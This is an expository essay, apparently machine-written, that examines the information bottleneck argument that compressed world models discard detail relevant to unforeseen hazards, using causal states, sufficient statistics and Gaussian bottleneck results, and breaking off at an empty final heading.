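# The information bottleneck argument that compressed world models discard detail relevant to unforeseen hazards

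## World models, compression and the argument in outline

A world model is a learned system that turns observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change, often given the actions of a robot or other agent. Engineers use world models to test actions before carrying them out, so a robot arm can compare several pushes without moving. The internal state holds far less data than the camera images behind it, and the information bottleneck argument starts from this reduction in data. According to the argument, a system that keeps only a small summary of its observations must lack some detail, and some of that detail will matter for a danger nobody anticipated when training the system. The strength of the argument depends on what "compressed", "relevant" and "unforeseen" mean, and most of these ideas have exact definitions in information theory and statistics.

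### The parts of a world model

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a system simple enough to show the parts. An encoder, here a neural network, maps the camera frame o at time t to a code z, a short list of numbers. A predictor takes that code and an action a, and outputs an estimate of the next code:

z_t = enc(o_t),  ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t)

In a world model, the code is also called the latent state. To plan, the software encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal, runs the predictor forward under many candidate action sequences, and picks the sequence whose last predicted code is closest to the goal's code. The robot carries out the first few actions and then plans again from a new frame, and between frames the planner uses only the codes.

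LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a world model trained to predict the code of the next observation instead of its pixels. An encoder could reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every frame the same code, but that code would carry no information about the frame. Maes and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training loss, which pushes the codes to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

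Many encoders take a whole history as input instead of one frame. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes the code as z = φ(h), where h lists all past observations and actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a reason for this with the example of a closed drawer, which looks the same whether or not a latch holds it, although the same pull has different results in the two cases. An encoder cannot distinguish the cases from one frame, but it can if the history includes a failed pull.

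### Why designers want small codes

The plainest reason to compress is to save computation. Most world models use attention-based networks, in which computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, the units that make up the code. In *Planning in 8 Tokens*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) replaced an encoder that used 784 tokens per image with one that used 8, or 128 bits in all, and had a navigation model plan routes with each. Planning a route took 178.78 seconds with the large code and 4.83 seconds with the small one. With the small code, however, trajectory error was about 9 per cent higher on one dataset (1.373 compared with 1.262) and about 31 per cent higher on another (1.391 compared with 1.065).

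Some of that speed comes from the small code being discrete, as well as from its having fewer tokens. The predictor fills in each discrete token once, while the older design refines its output over hundreds of steps. A rival encoder with 64 tokens produced larger errors on both datasets than the one with 8, so size alone does not determine quality. Kim, Seo and their co-authors accept that a 128-bit code must lose information and treat choosing what to preserve as the main design problem. Their encoder mainly preserves objects and spatial layout. To produce an image, a separate decoder generates plausible textures and shadows that the code does not contain.

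Noise is another reason to compress. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a position paper from the same Shanghai laboratory, points out that most of the variation in video comes from viewpoint, lighting, texture, sensor noise and background clutter. It defines a world model as a compression, under finite computing resources, of the way the physical world changes state. A predictor that has to forecast the flicker of a lamp uses capacity on something it cannot get right and nobody needs. In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, a review of learning without labels, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) count the encoder's ability to drop noisy or unpredictable input as an advantage of joint-embedding designs.

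Small codes can also help a model generalise, because they leave less room for accidental patterns in the training data. Learning theory bounds the gap between a model's performance on training examples and on new ones, and some of these bounds tighten as the code carries fewer bits about its input. But the bounds assume that the new examples come from the same source as the training data. If the source changes, compression can hurt. *Physical AI* gives the hypothetical example of a training set in which every heavy container is red, so colour predicts whether a lift will succeed. A small code could keep the colour and drop subtler cues to weight, so the model would do very well on containers like those in training but could misjudge a heavy blue one.

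The smallest code is not necessarily the best one. *Physical AI* notes that a logo has no bearing on whether a cup will spill but may be essential for identifying a chemical reagent. It also cites DIAMOND, a world model for Atari games in which fine visual detail affected the behaviour that agents learned. Kim similarly holds that a latent state is good when it preserves what its task requires, and that keeping more is not a merit in itself.

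### Bits, relevance and sufficiency

Entropy, H(X), measures uncertainty about a quantity X as the average number of bits needed to specify its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. If X is the roll of a fair die and Y is whether the roll is even, I(X;Y) is one bit. Entropy and mutual information are both averages weighted by how often events happen, regardless of how much damage those events do.

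The data processing inequality is the theorem that no processing of a code can add information about the thing encoded. If an encoder computes a code T from X alone, then I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), and if someone computes a quantity M from T alone, then I(M;Y) ≤ I(T;Y). Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the plate easier to read, but it adds no information about the plate.

The loss has an exact size. There are two ways to split up the information that X and T together carry about Y:

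I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T)

The vertical bar means "given". Since T comes from X alone, it adds nothing for someone who already has X, so I(T;Y|X) = 0. What remains is

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = I(X;Y|T)

In words, the information lost about Y is whatever the original input could still reveal about Y to someone holding the code.

When that loss is zero, T is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the data's information about a stated target. For example, if a coin of unknown bias is tossed ten times, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias, because the order of heads and tails adds no information about the bias.

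Many summaries of the same data can be sufficient, including the data itself. A minimal sufficient statistic T is the coarsest of them. It can be computed from any other sufficient statistic S, so T = f(S) for some function f, and it leaves out everything irrelevant to its target. In the coin example, the pair "heads in the first five tosses, heads in the last five" is sufficient, but the total is minimal, since it can be found by adding the two numbers in the pair.

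### The information bottleneck

The bottleneck itself comes from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. Earlier theory of lossy compression needed a distortion function, a rule fixed in advance for how bad each kind of error is. For speech, to take their example, nobody knows the right rule. Tishby and colleagues replaced it with a second variable, Y, and defined the relevant information in a signal X as the information X provides about Y. The best encoder is then the one that minimises

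I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The first term counts the bits the code keeps about the input, and the second counts the bits it keeps about the target. The number β, zero or larger, sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. From β = 0 to β = 1, the best code puts every input in a single class, because the data processing inequality keeps I(T;Y) from exceeding I(X;T), so the weighted second term cannot outweigh the first. Larger values favour keeping more, and as β grows without limit the code approaches one that keeps all the information X contains about Y. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) uses the same objective, with the same sign, and describes the same behaviour as β rises.

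Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun present the information bottleneck method as a looser form of minimal sufficiency, in which the encoder may be random and the code may keep only part of I(X;Y).

One property of the optimal encoder carries much of the weight in what follows. Tishby and colleagues proved that it satisfies

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a forecast of Y made from the code approximates one made from the full input. The input x enters the formula only through p(y|x), the forecast of Y given x. Two inputs that give the same forecast therefore have the same chance of receiving each code at any value of β, and raising β adds only detail about Y.

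The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of Y and on the joint distribution p(x,y), which the method takes as given. Tishby and colleagues leave estimating that distribution from samples to other work. In their speech example, a transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than that of the sound wave but loses no information about the words. If the target were the speaker's identity instead, a transcript would be a poor code.

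In a world model, X is the history and Y is some aspect of the future. If Y is the entire future, the minimal sufficient code groups together all histories that imply the same probabilities for everything to come. These groups are called causal states, and *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) works out their connection with the bottleneck. Real training often departs from this ideal, and a trained encoder can keep more information than the optimal code, or less. The loss for LeWorldModel, for instance, combines a squared prediction error with the term that spreads out the codes, and includes no mutual information term.

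### The argument

For example, a robot might move pallets in a warehouse. Its camera shows the position of the next pallet, which affects nearly everything the robot will do and see in the coming minute. Very rarely, the picture also shows a frayed cable. The fraying changes nothing that the camera records that day, but the cable may later start a fire. The engineers trained the robot's world model to predict the movement of pallets, their recordings contain no fire, and nobody listed cables as a danger. In the camera's image, fraying is a small patch of texture, and texture is among the details that both *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* and the 8-token encoder treat as disposable.

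The argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. A useful code is compressed: it carries fewer bits than the observations behind it.
2. What the code keeps depends on a target and a training distribution.
3. An unforeseen hazard, meaning a source of harm that neither the training target nor the designers' list of dangers included, appears in neither the target nor the training distribution.
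4. So the code lacks detail about some unforeseen hazard.
5. Nothing downstream that works from the code alone can restore that detail.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute but establishes little by itself, because the detail that compression discards may not matter. For example, the number of heads in ten coin tosses is a compressed version of the full sequence, but it is just as good for estimating the coin's bias.

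Premise 2 holds exactly for an optimal bottleneck code, by the encoder equation above. For trained systems it is closer to a well-supported empirical generalisation. Kim calls the training objective a choice of compression target, which fixes what the latent state must retain and, by implication, what it should discard. *Physical AI* turns the same idea into a requirement that designers state the set of questions that must be answerable from a latent state, the time horizon and the tolerance for error.

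*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* supports premise 3, warning that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training corpus. But a corpus that lacks a harm can still contain its early signs. The recordings can include no fires and still show hundreds of cables, a few of them frayed. An encoder might represent cables rather well simply because the robot has to steer around them.

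The step to 4 is therefore the doubtful one. An optimal code drops whatever its target does not need, but an ordinary trained network may keep some of those details even though its training did not require them. A defender of the argument can rely on the word "some" and argue that possible hazards are too many and too varied for a small code to hold the signs of all of them. This claim is more plausible but weaker, because it does not identify which hazard's signs are lost or show that the hazard is at all likely.

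Statement 5 is the data processing inequality, a theorem, but it holds only with the qualifier "from the code alone". It does not cover information from a second sensor or from re-examining the stored image.

### Three kinds of discarded detail

The argument also treats all missing detail alike, although encoders lose detail for quite different reasons.

Some detail, such as the exact pattern of sensor noise in a single frame, is irrelevant to any future observation. Given the rest of the history, it does not change the probability of anything the robot will observe, so when Y is the whole future, the loss I(X;Y|T) from discarding it is zero. The argument has almost no force for such detail, except when harm happens out of the robot's sight. For example, a gas leak might injure people in a room the robot never enters and leave no trace in anything it later records. A code could then be sufficient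 for every future observation and still lack the warning sign.

Other detail is relevant but doesn't fit in the available memory. Suppose the frayed cable does raise the chance that the camera will see smoke next month. A sufficient code for the whole future would keep the fraying. A code of limited size cannot keep every such detail, and training favours those that most reduce average error. The argument has real force here, but the loss depends on how much the code is allowed to hold. A larger code, or a larger β, would keep the fraying, so the question becomes which details are dropped first and how much memory it would take to keep them.

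The remaining detail is irrelevant in training and becomes relevant once the world changes. Suppose the cables in the recorded warehouse carried no current, so frayed and sound cables led to identical futures, and an electrician later connects them. The optimal code merges the two kinds of cable at every value of β, so extra memory does not help. The argument is strongest in this case, but only a code that discards everything its target does not need must merge them. An encoder that keeps surplus detail may preserve the difference by luck. Engineers could add the condition of the cables to the target if they foresaw the connection, but the hazard would then no longer be unforeseen.

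In practice, a memory limit can be hard to tell from a change in the world. If a frayed cable starts a fire once in ten years and the recordings cover only two, the data may look exactly as they would if fraying were harmless. Engineers who see that the code ignores the cable cannot tell from those recordings whether a larger code would have kept it.

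## When compression loses nothing about the future

A code can be much smaller than the observations behind it and still keep all their information about the future. If many different histories lead to the same forecast, an encoder can give them all the same code, and a predictor using that code does as well as one using the full recording. Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes that dates from the late 1980s, defines the smallest code that keeps all of this information.

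### Causal states and their cost

Let X be the entire past of a process and Y its entire future. The excess entropy, E = I(X;Y), is the information they share. The data processing inequality implies that no code computed from the past can carry more than E bits about the future.

Causal states group pasts by the forecast they imply, so two pasts x and x′ share a state when

p(Y|x) = p(Y|x′)

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, picture the grouping as a series of splits. They first put together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next observation. They then split each group whose members give different probabilities for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. The groups that remain after all the splits are the causal states.

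If S stands for the causal state, the memory needed to store it is its entropy, which has the name statistical complexity:

C_μ = H(S)

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states keep all of E and that no other code does so with less memory:

1. The forecast from a causal state is, by definition, the forecast from any past in it. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so the uncertainty about a future of any length is the same given S as given X. Therefore I(S;Y) = E.
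2. Suppose another code R also keeps all of E. It cannot give one value to pasts from two different causal states, because the forecast from that value would be a blend of two different forecasts, and a blend has more entropy than its parts have on average. (Blending "certainly 0" with "certainly 1" gives a coin toss.) Each value of R therefore lies inside a single causal state, so S = g(R) for some function g.
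3. Applying a function to a quantity cannot raise its entropy, so H(S) ≤ H(R).

The causal state is thus the minimal sufficient statistic for the future. It is also unique, since any other code that predicts as well with as little memory groups histories in the same way under different labels, except perhaps for histories that have probability zero.

A world model also has to update its code without the old frames. Causal states allow this because the current state and the next observation together determine the next state. If two pasts imply the same probabilities for every future, they still do after the same new observation is added to both. A system can therefore delete its recordings permanently.

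Such a code can carry information from arbitrarily far back. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, give the example of the Even Process, a random string in which 1s come only in unbroken runs of even length. If an odd number of 1s has appeared since the last 0, the next symbol must be a 1. A code with two states, odd and even, can always track this, but any fixed window of recent symbols will sometimes be too short because a run can be any length.

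### How the bottleneck recovers causal states

Causal states come from a definition and bottleneck codes from an optimisation. In their 2000 note, Shalizi and Crutchfield argued that the two should coincide as β grows without limit. They made the argument for the simple case in which an output depends only on the current input, and left open whether the iterative procedure for computing bottleneck codes still works in that limit. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, proved the result for time series. With the past as input and the future as target, they choose the code T that maximises

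I(T;Y) − λI(X;T)

This is the bottleneck objective divided by −β, with λ = 1/β as the penalty on memory, in bits of prediction per bit stored. The optimal encoder has the same formula as before, with β replaced by 1/λ. As λ shrinks toward zero, the exponential in that formula magnifies every difference in D, the mismatch between a past's forecast and a code's forecast. In the limit, each past is assigned with certainty to the code whose forecast is closest to its own. If the number of codes is unrestricted, every past can have a code that matches its forecast exactly, so that D is zero. The resulting groups of pasts are the causal states.

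The penalty has to approach zero without reaching it. At λ = 0 memory is not penalized, so every sufficient code scores the same, including a complete copy of the past. At any positive λ, a sufficient code R scores worse than the causal states by λ(H(R) − C_μ). Training for prediction alone therefore does not select the minimal code, and a model trained that way may keep any amount of detail it doesn't need for prediction. At a fixed positive λ, the bottleneck generally predicts less well in order to use less memory.

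### A process with four states and two bits

Still and colleagues tried the method on a process that repeats 0011 for ever. They used histories of three symbols and futures of two:

| Last three symbols | Next two symbols |
|---|---|
| 001 | 10 |
| 011 | 00 |
| 110 | 01 |
| 100 | 11 |

Each history has probability one quarter and a different future, so there are four causal states and C_μ = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Since the history determines the future exactly, E is also 2 bits. As the penalty on memory fell, the method found these four states and captured both bits. A longer history would add no information about the future, because the four states already identify the current position in the cycle.

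This process is a weaker counterexample to the unqualified claim than it looks, though. Still and colleagues describe the four-state code as involving no compression, because a three-symbol history has only two bits of entropy. The code takes less storage than a long recording, but it drops no information about the past. A real counterexample needs a process with some randomness, so that the past contains information irrelevant to the future.

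### When memory exceeds shared information

The Golden Mean Process, which Still and colleagues also tested, produces 0s and 1s with equal probability, except that a 1 always follows a 0. Only the last symbol affects the forecast. There are two causal states, "last symbol 1", with probability 2/3, and "last symbol 0", with probability 1/3, so

C_μ = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

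A three-symbol history from this process has about 2.25 bits of entropy. The code that the method found keeps only 0.92 bits, or 41 per cent, and predicts the future as well as the full history does. Longer histories contain more that can be discarded. A thirty-symbol history has about 20.25 bits, and the code still needs only 0.92 bits to predict equally well.

Not every process allows such a saving. Still and colleagues also examined a process that repeatedly produces two random symbols followed by a third that is 1 if those two differ and 0 otherwise. With three-symbol histories, its eight causal states take up as much memory as the histories themselves, about 2.98 bits.

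For the Golden Mean Process, E is only about 0.25 bits, so the code stores 0.92 bits to carry 0.25 bits of information about the future. Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009), in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, give a formula for the gap. In terms of the future Y, it amounts to

C_μ = E + H(S|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about the present state that remains after seeing the entire future. If the next symbol is 0, the last one must have been 1, so no uncertainty remains. If the next symbol is 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the two states are equally likely. Later symbols do not help, because the process then continues the same way from either state. The remaining uncertainty is therefore 2/3 × 1 bit, or about 0.67 bits, which accounts for the gap.

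A lossless encoder must store those extra 0.67 bits. The next symbol is 1 with probability one half in one state and probability one in the other, so the code has to distinguish the two states. Given how often each state occurs, that takes 0.92 bits, however little the distinction improves the forecast on average.

The gap between C_μ and E can be far larger. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe processes that look almost random, so E is close to zero, but contain faint correlations over very long stretches. An optimal predictor has to store whatever those correlations depend on, and C_μ is infinite for many processes with infinitely many causal states. The early sign of a rare harm could be a correlation of this type, which barely affects average prediction but takes a lot of memory to track.

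### Codes for agents that act

A robot's future depends on what it does, so a forecast has to be conditional on actions. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, start from what they call an interface, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. They assume that outcomes never depend on later actions. Two histories h and h′, each now a record of both actions and outcomes, are equivalent when

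p(future outcomes | h, future actions) = p(future outcomes | h′, future actions)

for every possible sequence of future actions and outcomes. The resulting groups are the memory states of the ε-transducer, a machine that takes in actions and gives out outcomes with the right probabilities. Barnett and Crutchfield introduced it in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) and proved that it is optimal. It does for agents what causal states do for processes that an observer only watches.

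Rosas and colleagues proved that every predictive world model of an interface reduces to the same model, the ε-transducer, which is therefore the smallest predictive model of that interface. A model is predictive if its state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what the history provides. The reduction merges states that give the same outcome probabilities for each action and the same probabilities of moving to each merged group.

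Any encoder that computes its code from the history satisfies this condition. Models outside the predictive class can have fewer states, but some of them use negative numbers in place of probabilities, so their internal states cannot be sampled. Later work also relies on the ε-transducer as a minimal model. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) constructs it as the smallest predictive model of an interface. *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents* (2026) treats it as the smallest exact agent with classical memory, among those whose current state, input and output determine the next state.

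"Lossless" here means lossless for a fixed set of actions and outcomes. Suppose a robot's camera records someone locking a drawer and walking away, and the drawer looks the same locked or unlocked. If the robot can only look, all later frames have the same probabilities whether or not the person locked the drawer, so the ε-transducer merges the two histories. If the robot can also pull the handle, the histories differ in what a pull would do, so the ε-transducer keeps them apart. Both codes are lossless for the actions and outcomes they were built for. But if engineers later fit an arm to the robot that could only look, its code won't show whether the drawer was locked, even though its camera recorded the locking.

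An action also has to occur in the data. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) derives an ε-transducer from the joint behaviour of an agent and its environment. If the agent never takes some action after a given history, the model's output for that action is only a placeholder symbol. If the agent never pulls the handle after either of two histories, both get the same placeholder, so the effect of a pull cannot distinguish them, even though "pull" is on the robot's list of actions.

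### What losslessness requires

For a code to lose nothing about what a system will actually observe, four conditions have to hold:

- The designers know the true probabilities of the process.
- The target is the whole observable future, under every action the system may take.
- The memory is large enough to hold the causal states.
- The process stays the same between training and use.

Shalizi and Crutchfield's proofs also assume that observations and time are discrete. They expect more advanced mathematics to remove those restrictions, but find it unclear how to relax the requirement that the process stay the same.

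These conditions can hold even if nobody has thought of the hazard. A lossless code keeps the fraying if the fraying makes smoke more likely to appear on camera later. If the camera will pass the cable again, the fraying also helps predict what later frames will show, and that alone is enough for a lossless code to keep it. When all four conditions hold, the only hazards outside the target are those that never affect what the sensors record, like the gas leak in the unvisited room.

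Real training targets are usually much shorter than the whole future, so a slow hazard can fall outside them. In the 0011 process, an encoder trained to predict only the next symbol needs just two states, one for histories that precede a 0 and one for those that precede a 1. This one-bit code predicts the next symbol perfectly but leaves the symbol after that equally likely to be 0 or 1. Shalizi and Crutchfield note more generally that two histories can lead to the same predictions for the next L observations and different predictions after that. A code that merges them predicts the shorter target just as well and uses less memory. Even with unlimited data, a code could discard the fraying of a cable that burns months later.

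The condition that designers know the true probabilities fails for a rare hazard. Still and colleagues applied their method to samples of only 100 symbols. In a short sample, chance patterns make the past look more informative about the future than it is, so they subtract a correction for each state. With their settings, an extra state must add more than about 0.023 bits to the estimated information about the next two symbols to outweigh this correction. The method correctly found two states for the Golden Mean Process. But a separate state for a history that occurs one time in a thousand can add at most about 0.011 bits, so the correction would rule it out however harmful the outcome that followed. Doubling the recording's length halves the correction.

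If the process changes after training, a code's loss I(X;Y|T) can be exactly zero under the old probabilities and positive under the new ones. This can happen with the cables that carried no current until an electrician connected them. The old causal states merge frayed and sound cables in that case, provided the camera will not see the fraying again. It can also happen if the recorded warehouse never had a frayed cable. Histories that include one then have probability zero, and the uniqueness theorem allows a minimal code to put them in any state.

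## What a limited memory must lose, and what it loses first

A lossless code needs enough memory to hold every causal state. For many processes, no finite number of code values is enough, even when the mechanism generating them is very small.

### Two hidden states, infinitely many causal states

Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, tested a source with two hidden states, A and B. At each step the source stays in the same state or switches, with equal probability. It outputs a 1 when it moves from B to A and a 0 otherwise.

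A 1 therefore tells the observer that the source is now in A. Each 0 after that makes B more likely, and after n zeros in a row the probability of B is n/(n+1). The next symbol is a 1 half the time from B and never from A, so

p(next symbol is 1 | n zeros since the last 1) = n / (2(n+1))

For n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 this gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5. The values keep rising towards 1/2, so no two run lengths have the same forecast. Each run length is therefore a separate causal state, and there are infinitely many of them.

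A code with a finite number of values must give at least two run lengths the same value. The last section proved that a code loses information about the future when it merges histories with different forecasts. The information bottleneck argument's claim that a limited memory must lose information is therefore correct in this case.

The loss can still be tiny. Suppose a code counts zeros up to nine and uses an eleventh value for "ten or more". The source is in that last group about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the forecasts merged there all lie between 0.45 and 0.5. Marzen and Crutchfield argue that for this source the lost information shrinks roughly exponentially as the number of code values grows. The exact run length also has an entropy of only about 2.7 bits, because long runs are rare, so a memory that could expand without limit when needed would use little space on average.

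For some other sources, even a memory that is finite only on average cannot hold the causal states. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, studied hidden Markov chains, mechanisms that move at random among a finite number of hidden states and output a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the mechanism can keep a list of probabilities for the hidden states and update it after every symbol. In one of their examples, with only two hidden states, the possible lists form a Cantor set, the fractal left after removing the middle of an interval, then the middle of each remaining piece, and so on forever. This set has uncountably many points, and the statistical complexity C_μ is infinite.

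Jurgens and Crutchfield call the predictive models of these processes "generically infinite-state". The Even Process and the Golden Mean Process have finite predictive models because, in their generators, the current state and the output together determine the next state. In the source with states A and B, the next state after a 0 from state A can be either A or B, and this uncertainty increases the number of distinct forecasts.

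### The price of a smaller loss

Since some loss is unavoidable for these processes, it helps to know how fast it falls as memory grows. Marzen and Crutchfield measure the loss by predictive distortion, the information about the future that the past contains and the code lacks:

d = I(X;Y|T) = E − I(T;Y)

It ranges from zero for a lossless code to E for a code that carries no information about the future.

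To bound the memory needed, they built a code from the observer's list of probabilities. With three hidden states, each list is a point in a triangle. They laid a grid of cells of width ε over the space of lists and used one code value, or feature, for each cell that contains any. Nearby lists give similar forecasts, so for small cells d shrinks at least about as fast as ε. The number of occupied cells grows as (1/ε)^dim, where dim is the box-counting dimension of the set of lists. The dimension is 1 for a line, 2 for a filled triangle and usually a fraction for a fractal. Combining the two relations gives

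number of features ~ (1/d)^dim

One of their examples has three hidden states and three symbols. The source stays in its current state 90 per cent of the time, and each state outputs its own symbol 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent. The dimension is about 1.9. Halving d therefore multiplies the number of features by 2^1.9, or about 3.7, and cutting d to a tenth multiplies it by about 79. Another three-state source has a dimension of about 0.3, so halving d takes only 23 per cent more features. The increase looks smaller in bits, since even at dimension 1.9 each halving of d adds just 1.9 bits to a fixed-length label.

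These figures are upper bounds on the number of features needed. Marzen and Crutchfield counted the cells of one particular grid, and a better code might reach the same distortion with fewer features. Some loss is necessary only because there are infinitely many causal states, so no finite set of features can reach d = 0. This does not rule out any positive value of d, however small.

A simple floor does follow from the size of the code. A code with K values carries at most log₂ K bits about anything, so

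d ≥ E − log₂ K

For a source with three hidden states, E is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the floor disappears once the code has three values.

The floor matters more when the past and future share a great deal of information. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) cut blocks of text in half and estimated the mutual information between the halves, using probabilities from a large language model. In old books and Wikipedia, this shared information grew as a power of the block's length across thousands of tokens. They also proved that a language model can capture these dependencies only if the state in which it stores past text grows at least that fast. Earlier estimates of the exponent run from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.5, text four times as long needs a state at least twice as large, and a state of fixed size falls further short of that minimum as the text lengthens. These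 measurements are of text, though, and in video of the same warehouse routine every day, the past and future may share much less.

The amount of data limits the code, as memory does. The error in an estimate of d falls with the square root of the number of observations, and Marzen and Crutchfield argue that nobody can justify features finer than that error. Four times as much data halves the error, and at dimension 1.9 that would justify at most about 3.7 times as many features. A designer with unlimited memory but only two years of recordings would still have to leave some causal states merged.

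### Fixed-size summaries in statistics

Statisticians reached a similar result in the 1930s for a simpler problem. The problem was whether a summary of n independent measurements from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ can stay the same size as n grows and still be sufficient for θ.

It can if the distribution belongs to an exponential family, which means that its density has the form

p(x|θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ)·s(x) − A(θ))

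Here s(x) is a fixed list of numbers computed from one measurement. Multiplying the densities of n measurements adds their exponents, so θ interacts with the data only through the total s(x₁) + … + s(x_n). That total is a sufficient statistic, and anyone can update it by adding s(x) for each new measurement and then discarding the measurement. For coin tosses, the total is the number of heads. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, it is the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) also lists the binomial and Poisson distributions as exponential families.

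Conversely, the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem states that, under certain regularity conditions, only exponential families have sufficient statistics of fixed size. For other models, according to *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015), the dimension of any sufficient statistic grows with the sample size. A standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. A sufficient summary for its centre must keep essentially every measurement, though it can discard their order.

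One condition of the theorem, as stated in *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026), is that the range of possible values does not depend on θ. The theorem fails without this condition, and *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) gives the uniform distribution as the exception. If measurements are uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest one is sufficient by itself, although the family is not exponential.

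The theorem supports the claim that small exact summaries are unusual, but it applies only loosely to world models. It assumes independent measurements of one fixed unknown, whereas a robot receives a stream of frames that depend on earlier ones. The size of a summary in the theorem is also the number of values it contains, not the number of bits. Someone could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their decimal digits, and the theorem's regularity conditions exist partly to exclude such tricks.

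The theorem also covers only exact sufficiency, so it doesn't measure how much an inexact summary loses. For example, the median reduces a large Cauchy sample, which may contain millions of measurements, to a single number, yet it estimates the centre as precisely as the best method could from 81 per cent as many measurements.

### Which details enter the code first

A limited code has to rank details, and the information bottleneck gives an exact ranking when all the variables are Gaussian, meaning that they jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved this case. One can rewrite the input and target as pairs of components, so that each input component is correlated with one target component and with nothing else. If the correlation in a pair is ρ, the optimal code ignores that input component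 until

β > 1/ρ²

The reason is visible in a single pair. Let x have variance 1, and let the code store t = ax + noise, with noise of variance 1. The code then holds ½ log(1 + a²) about the input, and its information about the target is

I(t;y) = ½ log[(1 + a²) / (1 + a²(1 − ρ²))]

When a is small, the first quantity is close to a²/2 and the second to ρ²a²/2. The first small amount of memory therefore yields ρ² bits of prediction per bit stored, and further memory yields less. The bottleneck objective gives a bit of prediction β times the weight of a bit of memory, so storing the component improves the objective only if βρ² exceeds 1.

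The formulas of Chechik and colleagues also give the memory that each component receives above its threshold. For three components with correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the figures are:

| Correlation ρ | β at which it enters | Information the input holds about the target | Memory it receives at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 1.20 bits | 4.36 bits |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.21 bits | 2.52 bits |
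| 0.1 | 100 | 0.007 bits | 0 bits |

The optimal code uses almost seven bits to describe the two stronger components before it begins to encode the weakest. Most of those bits refine the description of the stronger two, with very little benefit. A designer who looks only at the amount of memory might therefore wrongly expect seven bits to be enough to include the third.

What a limited memory loses first depends on what it must predict, including how far ahead. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) applies the method to a mass on a spring under random pushes. The mass's current position and velocity together contain all the information its past provides about its future. With little memory, the best code is one noisy number that combines the two, and a second number is added only after the memory passes a threshold. The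 best combination changes with the forecast interval, so a code tuned to predict one second ahead can keep a different feature from one tuned to predict a minute ahead.

Components also enter the code one by one outside the Gaussian case. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) derives the same threshold, 1/ρ², where ρ is now the largest correlation between any function of the input and any function of the target, conditional on what the code already contains. In *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014), Marzen and Crutchfield likewise found that predictive codes gain new features in steps as the permitted error falls.

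Those results describe optimal codes. Trained networks can drop information in a different order, and for reasons other than a shortage of memory. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols that combined the outputs of five hidden sources. Tracking each source separately takes 10 dimensions, and tracking all their joint combinations takes 242. They then replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer cannot tell which symbols are random, so the evidence about one source becomes entangled with the evidence about the others, and tracking the sources separately loses information.

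Within a few hundred training steps the networks settled on about ten dimensions anyway. With heavy noise they later used more dimensions and recovered much of what they had lost, but with light noise they kept the smaller code throughout training. Larger networks behaved similarly. This code loses the links between parts first. For example, an oil leak and an overheating motor might each have a probability of 1 per cent and always occur together. A code that stores only the two separate probabilities implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of having both at once, when the true chance is 1 in 100.

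### The frayed cable in numbers

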